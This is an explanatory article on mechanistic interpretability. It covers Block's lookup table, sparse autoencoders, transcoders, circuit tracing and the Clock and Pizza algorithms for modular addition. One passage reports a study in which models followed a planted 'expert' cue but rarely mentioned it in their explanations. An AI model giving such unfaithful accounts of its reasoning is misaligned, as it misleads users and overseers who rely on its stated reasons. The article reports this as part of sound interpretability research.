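# Using sparse autoencoder features and circuits as evidence of how a model computes

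## What correct answers leave open

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out what procedure the network follows. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside these models until they predict text well. Their methods for tasks such as adding two numbers or naming a capital city develop as a by-product, without a programmer writing them. Researchers look for these methods using features, which are internal signals that track a concept, and circuits, which are the paths by which features affect one another.

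Researchers look inside a model because two systems can give the same answers by different means. Suppose one pupil works out 12 × 11 and another has memorized the multiplication table. Both write 132. Asking for 13 × 12 may distinguish them because, as Cameron Yetman (2025) points out in *Representation in large language models*, a table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for it. But that question won't distinguish a pupil who multiplies from one who adds up twelve thirteens, since both methods give 156.

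### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme version of this problem. He imagined a machine that would pass the Turing test but that, he argued, has no intelligence at all. In that test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which.

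Block starts by making the behavioural test as strong as he can. Human judges are gullible. Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about two hundred lines fooled people in short conversations by picking out words such as "father" and returning a psychiatrist's stock question. So Block drops the judge and supposes that somebody has defined what counts as a sensible reply. He also asks only for the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. A paralysed person and a clever person who pretends to be stupid both keep that capacity, so the usual counterexamples to behaviourism no longer apply.

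Block then describes how the machine is built. English has a finite number of words and a typist can produce only so many in an hour, so the set of possible hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous. A large team of programmers keeps every conversation in which one party's contributions make sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and records the result on tape. When an interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and prints its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

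This machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, a programmer thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The games are brilliant, but nobody can learn from them how well the man plays chess.

Block argues that a capacity for the right behaviour is never enough by itself to make a system intelligent, because at least one way of producing that behaviour, retrieval from a giant list, disqualifies the system. He accepts that people normally judge intelligence by what a system can do. He also does not require an intelligent system to work as humans do, so Martians with quite different mental machinery could qualify.

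### What the size of the table rules out

Block argues that his machine need only be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and one logically possible counterexample refutes a definition. He acknowledges the objection that nobody could build it, and estimates, on admittedly arbitrary assumptions, that it would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

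That reply serves his purpose but is less help to someone assessing a real machine, for whom the physical objection is valuable. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) counts 10⁴⁰⁰ entries for a table that covers every 100-word conversation in a 10,000-word vocabulary. In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber used the same exponential growth to derive a bound. He took an estimate of 10¹²⁰ bits for the information capacity of the universe, increased it to 10²⁰⁰ for safety, and calculated that a store of that size could cover about 140 words of conversation, or less than a minute of speech.

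The bound depends on how the tester picks the questions, because a machine could easily store answers to a fixed list. Shieber therefore has the tester sample at random from all possible conversations. By his calculation, a machine that could sensibly handle fewer than half of all conversations would have about a one in 10²⁷ chance of handling at least 750 of 1,000 such samples sensibly. Success on enough new inputs therefore rules out pure storage.

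In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Hector Levesque imagines a person who cannot add, sitting in a room with a book and receiving lists of twenty ten-digit numbers to sum. Book A gives the correct sum for every possible list, which would take 10²⁰⁰ entries. Book B is a thin pamphlet containing a ten-by-ten table of the sums of single digits and four short procedures for carrying and working through the columns. Levesque holds that a person who memorises Book B has learned to add. He argues that since no one can store all the answers, the only way to produce them is to take the numbers apart and combine partial results, and that any procedure that does this deserves to be called addition.

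But the argument that a lookup table would be impossibly large depends on the size of the problem, as Levesque himself says. A table for the sum of two ten-digit numbers needs 10²⁰ entries, which he put at the limit of what engineers could build at the time. People often ask language models much smaller questions. There are only ten thousand ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and a table of their sums would fit in a small file, so the argument doesn't apply to a question like 36 + 59.

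A correct answer to a new input rules out only pure storage. Yetman discusses a translation program that files words by pairs of adjacent letters. It has stored "kitten" with the French *chaton*, and when it meets the new word "kitty" it finds enough shared letter pairs to answer *chaton* again, correctly. It would presumably give the same answer for "kitchen", so a system can succeed on a new input through a resemblance that has little to do with meaning. Harder tests make this less likely. In a 2023 study that Yetman reviews, Li and colleagues trained a small language model on transcripts of the board game Othello, leaving out a quarter of the game tree. When they tested it on ordinary games, 99.98% of its moves were legal. Yetman takes this as strong evidence against a lookup table but only suggestive evidence about what process the model uses instead, which seems right.

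### Does the process matter?

In *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, Alex Grzankowski (2024) applies Block's argument to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. He criticizes a study in which Microsoft researchers gave GPT-4 tasks that drew on psychological research and concluded that it showed sparks of general intelligence. The researchers looked only at inputs and outputs, a method Grzankowski calls black-box interpretability.

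When a psychologist tests a child or watches a crow bend a straw into a tool, a good deal of background knowledge supports the conclusion that the child or crow is intelligent: evolution relates these brains to adult human brains, and anatomy shows that they work in similar ways. He objects that no such knowledge supports the same inference for a network trained on much of the internet. He also objects that good behaviour may be mimicry, so unless intelligence simply consists in behaving a certain way, good behaviour leaves open whether an intelligent process produced it. Clever Hans, a German horse of the early 1900s, tapped his hoof fourteen times when asked for 7 × 2, but was picking up unintended cues from the people around him.

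Clever Hans is an awkward example of why we need to look inside a system, because his examiners found the trick by studying only his behaviour. They put blinders on him, changed the questioner, and found that he failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Grzankowski grants that this was just better-controlled behavioural testing. Black-box methods can expose a particular trick once somebody has thought of it, but they struggle to show that no other trick remains.

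Some philosophers and computer scientists reject the demand for a hidden process. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, illustrates their view with Pietro, who has talked in perfect Italian for an hour. They think it is silly to say that he is only faking fluency, because being fluent just means being able to talk like that. Levesque also sides with Turing. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarises their method as a series of increasingly demanding tiers, from adequate conversation through olympiad gold medals to revolutionary discoveries, chosen because people judge one another's intelligence the same way.

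For many purposes, a correct answer is enough. A user who wants a correct translation, or a mathematician with a proof that a computer can check, has little reason to care how the model arrived at it. The process matters when someone makes a claim about it, or has to rely on the model in cases that nobody has tested. Grzankowski imagines two lending models that both turn down every Hispanic American applicant. One responds to a bizarre, financially irrelevant property that happens to coincide with ethnicity, while the other represents ethnicity and uses it. Their decisions match, but a bank would have to fix them differently, and Grzankowski thinks the moral faults differ as well. Behavioural evidence still has value, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) usefully treats evidence from inside a model as a complement to it.

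### From prompt to answer in a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. This list is called the residual stream, and each token position has its own. Each layer of the network reads from the residual stream and adds its output to it.

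A typical layer has two parts. Attention carries information between positions. For example, at the word "is", it can bring over what earlier layers have added at "France". Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own pattern of where to take information from. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer then works on each position separately. It contains thousands of neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the residual stream and adds a corresponding contribution back. After dozens of such layers, the model converts the list at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If all goes well, "Paris" gets the highest probability. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

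The numbers a network computes while producing an answer are its activations. Anyone with access to the model can record all of them, but the values alone don't explain how the model reaches its answer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) uses the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical hardware that runs the procedure. For language models, researchers understand the hardware very well but don't know the procedure.

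### Features, superposition, circuits and interventions

A feature is a direction or unit inside a model whose activation researchers take to stand for one concept or function. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It activates when a text names the bridge or describes it as "the colored bridge in SF", in several languages, and also for pictures of it. Researchers found it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the model's activations from a few active features out of a large set.

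"Direction" here means a particular pattern across many units. Researchers look at patterns because of superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Similarly, a piano can sound thousands of chords with 88 keys because each key belongs to many chords. A listener can usually name a chord played alone but has much more trouble when ten sound together. Overlapping features would likewise stay distinguishable as long as only a few are active at a time. Researchers still dispute how far real networks work this way.

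A circuit is a set of connected features or components that carries out a particular computation. Suppose a sentence says that John and Mary went to the shops together, then stops at "John gave a bottle of milk to". Most people would finish it with "Mary". Grzankowski describes how Wang and colleagues, in 2022, traced how GPT-2 Small, an early model with about 117 million parameters, finishes it. Some attention heads mark that "John" has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name. Nothing in this circuit concerns giving, or the fact that people seldom give things to themselves. Grzankowski concludes that the model completes this sentence by matching patterns and shows no linguistic competence with the verb. That conclusion is open to dispute, but the correct answer alone would have given no reason to question the model's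 competence.

An intervention changes an internal activation so that researchers can observe what follows. Interventions are needed because an activation may track a concept faithfully while the rest of the network makes no use of it. Ablation removes an activation, much as switching off a breaker shows which lights it powers. Steering amplifies or adds one. Beckmann and Queloz report that when researchers forced the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude answered a question about its physical form by saying it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Patching replaces an activation with its value from another input. For example, researchers can copy part of a run on "The capital of Italy is" into the run on France to see whether the answer becomes "Rome".

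Asking a model how it got its answer only produces more output. The model generates its explanation token by token, as it does everything else, and Block's machine could have sensible explanations stored on its tape, including an account of how it carries the one. Grzankowski calls the "just ask it!" method manifestly flawed. His example is Blake Lemoine, the former Google engineer who believed that the chatbot LaMDA was sentient partly because it had told him so. Reasoning that a model writes out before its answer is slightly different, because the text becomes input for the tokens that follow and so can affect the answer. Whether it did so in a given case also has to be tested.

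### The order of work

Researchers who want to establish how a model reached a particular kind of answer first state their claim and its rivals in a form that an experiment could disprove. They choose the units of analysis, which may be sparse autoencoder features, features from a related network, or plain neurons, and check that a candidate feature tracks the same concept across contexts. They compare the results with those from untrained networks and untrained feature sets to see how much of the apparent meaning would appear anyway. They then intervene on the feature to test whether the model uses it. Tracing a circuit and measuring what the tracing leaves out makes sense only after that test. Researchers can then try to tell a two-step inference from a recalled fact, work out what an arithmetic circuit computes, and swap parts between prompts to see whether they recombine. Finally, they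 look for another explanation that fits the same results and decide how much to claim.

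## State the claim and its rivals before looking inside

The claim that "the model really adds" is hard to test because nobody has said what would count against it. Researchers make it testable by naming the inputs it covers, the internal quantity the network is supposed to represent, and what should happen to the answer when they change that quantity. A more precise version might be that, for every pair of numbers below 113, this network represents the sum as an angle in its MLP activations and uses that angle to produce its answer. This version would be refuted if researchers removed the angle and the answers were unharmed.

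### Five claims of rising strength

Suppose somebody says that a model completes "The capital of France is" by representing the country and looking up its capital. This claim could mean any of five things, each requiring more evidence than the one before.

The weakest claim is that researchers can read the concept from the activations. A simple classifier trained on the activations at some layer can tell prompts about France from prompts about Italy, including prompts it wasn't trained on. This is easy to achieve because the word "France" is in the prompt, so it affects the residual stream whether or not any later layer uses it.

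A stronger claim is that a feature follows the concept across contexts. Like the Golden Gate Bridge feature, a France feature should respond to different descriptions of France, in different languages, which Beckmann and Queloz call sensitivity. It should also respond much less to Belgium or to Europe in general, which they call specificity.

The next claim, that the model uses the feature, requires evidence from an intervention, such as patching in the activation for Italy and getting "Rome". An equally large change that carries no information about countries should not have that effect.

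The fourth claim is that the model combines features, which requires it to represent the country and the relation "capital of" separately. Swapping France for Italy should then give "Rome", and swapping "capital of" for "language of" should give "French". A model that had stored "capital of France" and "Paris" as a single link would have no separate relation to swap.

The strongest claim is that researchers have identified the algorithm. To support it, they must describe every step from input to output, show that the description predicts the values inside the network, and rule out other procedures that would give the same answers.

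Evidence for one of these claims doesn't automatically support the next. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* with a model that refuses harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, then refusal can be read from that layer, but the layer may not compute it. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, then they affect refusal under the tested conditions, but they may not be *the* refusal mechanism, and the same change may fail on new kinds of prompt. They add that sparse autoencoders and automatically written descriptions of their features provide only observational evidence, although papers often describe the results in causal language.

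Even an intervention can give misleading evidence that a model uses a piece of information. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models' later explanations rarely mentioned it. To test whether the explanations still drew on the cue internally, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in one model that recovered the cue almost perfectly (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit). Intervening on this direction had a clearly larger effect than intervening on a random one of similar geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels, which carried no information about the cue, reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, so most of the apparent evidence of use did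 not depend on what the cue said. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) calls for matched interventions of this kind before anyone assigns a role to an attention head.

Eftekharizadeh fixed every measurement, control and decision rule before reading the final results, and analysed the test data once. Without these restrictions, a researcher can try layers and methods until one works and then report only that one. Under the same rules, if an intervention fails its control, the claim is "not established" rather than false, because the model might use the cue by a route that the experiment missed.

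### Four rival explanations

A claim about how a model gets its answers also needs rivals. There are four broad possibilities, and they predict different things.

| How the model gets the answer | Held-out inputs | Values inside the model | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answer | Fails, apart from lucky guesses and close copies of training examples | No intermediate value, only a link from input to answer | Cutting one link spoils one answer and spares its neighbours |
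| Shortcut correlation | Succeeds until the test separates the cue from the right answer | Signals follow the cue | Changing the cue alone changes the answer |
| Collection of rules of thumb | Succeeds where enough rules agree, with errors where they are sparse | Many partial signals, such as "in the 90s" or "ends in 5" | Removing one rule weakens a whole group of answers a little |
| Composition | Succeeds on new combinations of familiar parts | A separate value for each part, and often one for the result | Swapping one part gives the answer to the new combination |

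In practice, these possibilities can overlap. A model that works out 36 + 59 from "in the 90s" and "ends in 5" is both using rules of thumb and combining parts. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with many such rules. A single network can also contain several mechanisms. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) analyses small networks as a mixture of one family of circuits that memorizes and another that generalizes.

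The best behavioural test keeps some combinations out of training but leaves each of their parts in, and it breaks any known link between a superficial cue and the right answer. Such a test can rule out a lookup table and any shortcut the test controls for, but it can't distinguish between two correct procedures. In the same way, a correct answer to 13 × 12 doesn't show whether a pupil multiplied or used repeated addition.

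### Addition modulo a prime

Researchers have worked through this problem most thoroughly on addition modulo a prime number p. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by p. Hours on a clock work the same way, with 12 in place of p, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used p = 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

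A table of the training pairs would contain none of the roughly 8,900 test pairs, so it could only guess, and guessing would get one in 113 right. A table that also used the rule that order doesn't matter could answer 70 + 20 if the training set contained 20 + 70. With a random 30% of pairs used for training, it would answer about 30% of the held-out pairs. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) rules this out by using only pairs in which the first number is larger, which leaves 6,328. Even without that restriction, the network of Nanda and colleagues reached nearly 100% on held-out pairs, far more than either table could.

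Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but accuracy on held-out pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it rose sharply. This delayed jump is called grokking. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*. According to Beckmann and Queloz, the discovery came after one researcher went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run.

Nanda and colleagues tracked the network's internal mechanism during training and found that it grew gradually from about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, with almost no visible improvement on held-out pairs. The jump in accuracy came afterwards, as the training penalty on large weights removed what the network had memorized. The jump alone would suggest that the network suddenly found a method.

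*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) gives a more extreme case. Some networks trained on heavily corrupted answers scored 0.40%, yet idealized networks built from the wave patterns in their weights scored 95.8%. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. A more cautious interpretation is that researchers who knew the algorithm could find its components in the weights, but the network itself wasn't getting correct answers from them.

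### Adding by rotation

High accuracy on new pairs doesn't establish how the network adds. According to Nanda and colleagues, their network adds by rotating points around a circle. The numbers 0 to 112 are placed around the circle, with the number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers wind around the circle. Each number has two coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa), which the network learns as part of its embedding, the list of numbers it assigns to each input token.

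To add two numbers, the network has to find the coordinates of the combined angle. Two school identities provide them:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

Setting A = wa and B = wb gives cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). A sum and its remainder after division by 113 have the same angle, because 113 steps make a whole number of turns. For example, 100 + 50 = 150, which leaves a remainder of 37, so 150 and 37 are at the same angle.

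The network then gives every possible answer c a score, known as a logit:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. With a single frequency, the nearest wrong answers on the circle score about 0.998, which leaves too small a margin. Different wrong answers come close at other frequencies, so adding the scores from several frequencies puts the right answer well above the rest.

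This account makes predictions at every stage, and Nanda and colleagues checked most of them. They found strong waves in the embedding at only six frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of these (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). In the MLP activations, they examined ten directions, one for the cosine and one for the sine of each of the five frequencies. The predicted functions of a + b explained 93 to 98% of the variation along these directions. A sum of five cosine terms explained 95% of the variation in the final scores.

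When they also removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, predictions became markedly worse. Removing everything except those five reduced the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the MLP activations raised the loss to 5.27, above the 4.73 that results from giving every answer equal probability. This is strong evidence that the network uses these signals and combines them.

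The evidence for the complete algorithm was weaker. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues showed what went into the MLP layer and what came out, but didn't explain how the layer turned one into the other. Another algorithm with the same circles and the same answers was therefore still possible.

### The Clock and the Pizza

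In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found such an algorithm, which they named the Pizza; they named the rotation method the Clock. They trained two networks to add modulo 59. One was a standard transformer with learned attention. In the other, they fixed attention to weight the two numbers equally. Both learned to answer correctly, and both arranged the numbers in circles.

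The Clock needs to multiply a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b, and attention can do that. With fixed attention, the network can only average the two points before they reach the MLP layer. Two other identities show what averaging gives:

cos A + cos B = 2 cos((A + B)/2) cos((A − B)/2)

sin A + sin B = 2 sin((A + B)/2) cos((A − B)/2)

So the midpoint of the two numbers on the circle has the coordinates

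cos(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)]

The bracketed part gives a direction that depends only on the sum, and the factor in front sets how far the midpoint lies from the centre. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

Two problems remain. The angle is half what it should be, and when the factor in front is negative, the midpoint lands on the opposite side of the centre. Doubling the angle fixes both, since half a turn doubled is a full turn. The network can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| stays close to cos 2t, and MLP neurons can easily produce absolute values. The two algorithms end with these scores:

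Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both algorithms pick the same answer, but the Pizza's scores shrink when the two numbers lie nearly opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums are different. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but for the worst pairs the factor multiplying the scores falls to about 0.03. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

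Zhong and colleagues measured three differences:

| Measurement | Fixed attention (Pizza) | Learned attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetricity compares how a score responds to a small change in the first number's embedding and to the same change in the second's. In the Pizza, the two responses match because the network adds the embeddings before doing anything else. In the Clock, they usually differ because multiplication makes the effect of one number depend on the other. The fixed-attention network's design almost guarantees its near-perfect figure, so the other network's low figure is more informative.

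Distance irrelevance is close to 0 when the score of the right answer depends heavily on the difference between the two numbers, as it should in the Pizza algorithm, and higher when the score depends less on that difference. Measuring it requires only the network's outputs, so behavioural evidence could help to distinguish the two algorithms if researchers recorded the scores as well as the answers and knew which pattern to look for.

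When Zhong and colleagues also kept only one circle of the fixed-attention network at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

Zhong and colleagues also found solutions other than these two. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in clean circles, compared with 6 to 12% of the deeper ones. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which they left largely unexplained.

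### What later work changed

The Clock and the Pizza are still the best-known example of two different algorithms that reach the same accuracy, but later work has made the distinction between them much less clear.

Yip and colleagues worked out how the MLP layer in a Pizza network doubles the angle. Each neuron responds to the midpoint from a slightly different angle, and the layer adds up the responses, much like estimating the area under a curve by adding thin rectangles. This estimate was within 3 to 5% of the exact value. But they also found that the complete scores of this supposed Pizza network fitted the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86.

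This is because most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which contributes most where the Pizza is weakest. When Yip and colleagues looked only at the part of the layer that takes absolute values, the Pizza formula fit better than the Clock formula, 0.99 to 0.85. Zhong and colleagues got their 99% fit after isolating single circles, which would have removed much of the weaker wave's contribution. So the Pizza formula describes one component of the network well, but the network as a whole behaves more like a Clock.

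*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar account of simpler two-layer networks. Each neuron carries a noisy signal at one frequency, and because the neurons are spread evenly around the circle, their errors cancel, much as in a majority vote.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) question whether there are two algorithms at all. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they describe both as versions of one strategy, related to the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder alone leaves several candidates, but only 10 fits both. A prime such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors like this, but each frequency still narrows the answer to a group of candidates,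 and the groups overlap at the right one.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained 703 networks of each design for *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They also examined a Clock network published by Zhong and colleagues, and found the Pizza's flat disc of midpoints at the input to its MLP layer. They conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally, and that neither gradient symmetricity nor distance irrelevance always separates the two designs.

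Their evidence for a shared representation is strong, but "the same algorithm" goes too far, because by their own figures the fixed-attention and learned-attention networks still differed considerably on gradient symmetricity, by 0.78 compared with 1.35 for the most dissimilar pair of designs. Some neurons in the learned-attention networks also respond directly to the combined angle, as the Clock predicts. Whether the networks use one algorithm or two depends on how much detail counts as part of an algorithm, so a claim to have identified one should state its level of detail in advance.

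It is also unclear why training produces circles. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not find waves just because they can represent modular addition, and tries to derive the waves from the statistics of the training data.

Multiplication modulo a prime shows how the choice of measurement can mislead. Networks learn this task too, but their weights seemed to contain waves of every frequency, which suggested a different and messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent mess to the analysis, which ordered the numbers by size. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so two numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. For instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which equals 5 modulo 7. When the analysis orders the numbers by exponent instead, a few clean frequencies appear, and the network turns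 out to multiply by adding exponents.

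## Choose the units: sparse autoencoders, transcoders or neurons

Nanda and colleagues knew from trigonometry which waves to look for in a network that added numbers, but nobody knows in advance what to look for in a language model that answers questions about geography. Before testing whether the model represents France, researchers have to decide what kind of unit could represent France. It might be one of the model's own MLP neurons, or a feature that a second network has learned from the model's activations.

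From about 2023, many researchers preferred learned features to neurons, which seemed too muddled to study. The best-known example was a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and the leading explanation for them was superposition. In 2026, several groups studied neurons again and found them easier to understand than they had seemed.

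### Sparse autoencoders

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on small open models such as Pythia-70M, whose residual stream has 512 numbers at each token. The first half of an SAE, the encoder, turns an activation x into a list c of feature activations:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

Each row of M is the direction of one feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b sets how strong a match each feature needs before it becomes active. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation by adding up the feature directions, each multiplied by its strength:

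x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

Training adjusts M and b to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(|c₁| + |c₂| + |c₃| + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes the SAE to use few features for each activation. Cunningham and colleagues also fixed the length of every feature direction at 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty just by making the directions very long and the feature activations very small.

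A small example shows how this can recover more features than there are numbers. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the model uses three features whose directions are evenly spaced around a circle:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the first feature is active, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). With b set to zero, the encoder takes the dot product of this activation with each direction and gets 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, and the decoder rebuilds (2, 0) exactly.

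But the three directions add up to zero, so 3f₁ + f₂ + f₃ gives (2, 0) as well. Both descriptions have zero reconstruction error, but the sparsity penalty is 2α for the first and 5α for the second, so training favours the first. The penalty builds in the assumption that the model uses few features at a time, and we can't confirm that from the activation itself.

Recovery gets worse as more features are active together. If f₁ and f₂ both have strength 2, the activation is (1, 1.73) and the encoder computes 1, 1 and −2 for the three features. It picks out the right two features but at half their strength. If all three are equally active, they cancel out and no method could recover them.

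The penalty also makes the SAE's estimate of a feature's strength slightly too low. For a single feature of strength 2 and α = 0.2, the loss is lowest when the estimate is 1.9, because the penalty falls by more than the reconstruction error rises.

Researchers have to choose the size of the dictionary and how many features should be active. Pythia-70M's residual stream has 512 dimensions, so a dictionary twice that size has 1,024 features. Larger dictionaries can draw finer distinctions, but even at modest sizes Cunningham and colleagues found separate features for apostrophes in different contexts, such as "I'll" and "don't". It isn't obvious whether the model treats these as one thing or several. Raising the sparsity coefficient α leaves fewer active features to interpret but worsens the reconstruction. Some later designs fix the number of active features directly.

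Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe each SAE feature from text that activated it, then predict the feature's activation on other text using only the description. The predictions were more accurate for SAE features than for individual coordinates of the residual stream, although the advantage almost disappeared in the last layer. The result is weak evidence about how SAE features compare with MLP neurons because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, there was little reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything.

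The reconstruction error can be serious. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the residual stream at one layer with the output of a leading SAE of the time usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. A circuit needs SAEs at several layers, so the damage can build up.

### From describing a state to imitating a step

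An SAE reconstructs the same activation it reads, so it describes the model's state at that point. If a Texas feature is active in the residual stream at layer 15, information about Texas is probably present there. But the feature's activity doesn't show whether layer 15 computed that information or an earlier layer did and the residual stream carried it forward.

A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Each feature therefore stands for a small step of computation that detects one pattern in the input and adds another to the output. Researchers can follow the connections from one step to the next. However, a transcoder can match a layer's outputs without computing them the way the layer does.

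Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version called a cross-layer transcoder. Its features at layer ℓ read the residual stream x^ℓ:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

JumpReLU passes a number through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold, and otherwise outputs zero. Features at each layer can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one, so the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up contributions from all layers ℓ′ so far:

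ŷ^ℓ = Σ (ℓ′ = 1 to ℓ) W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) a^ℓ′

Keeping only the term in which ℓ′ equals ℓ gives an ordinary per-layer transcoder. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

L_error = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖²

L_sparsity = λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ · a_i^ℓ)

Here y^ℓ is the true MLP output, W_dec,i^ℓ contains all of feature i's decoder weights, and the researchers choose λ and c. Because the tanh function levels off at 1, the penalty for strongly active features is close to a count of them.

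Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest one for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with about 88 active on a typical token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. A 30-million-feature transcoder for Haiku had 235 active features and an error of 21.7%. When they replaced all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model with a transcoder, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts. They had excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or at least 80% confident, so easy cases didn't inflate this figure.

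Cross-layer transcoders produce shorter circuits because their features can write to later layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a chain of Copenhagen features seven steps long, while the cross-layer transcoder merged them into features at layer 1. The merged circuit is much easier to read, but it does not show the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, as the per-layer circuit does. If this reinforcement also happens in the original model, the cross-layer circuit misrepresents how the model works.

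### Reading what a neuron writes

Neurons need no second network. An MLP layer's output is already a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by one neuron's activation:

y = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + h₃w₃ + …

An MLP layer's output is the sum of its neurons' output vectors w, each multiplied by that neuron's activation h. This sum has the same form as an SAE's decoder, but it is exact, apart from a constant term in some models. In most recent models, h is the product of two values computed from the residual stream, one of which acts as a gate. Because h can be strongly positive or strongly negative, the neuron can add a multiple of either w or −w. Some researchers count these two directions as separate units and call them the neuron's two poles.

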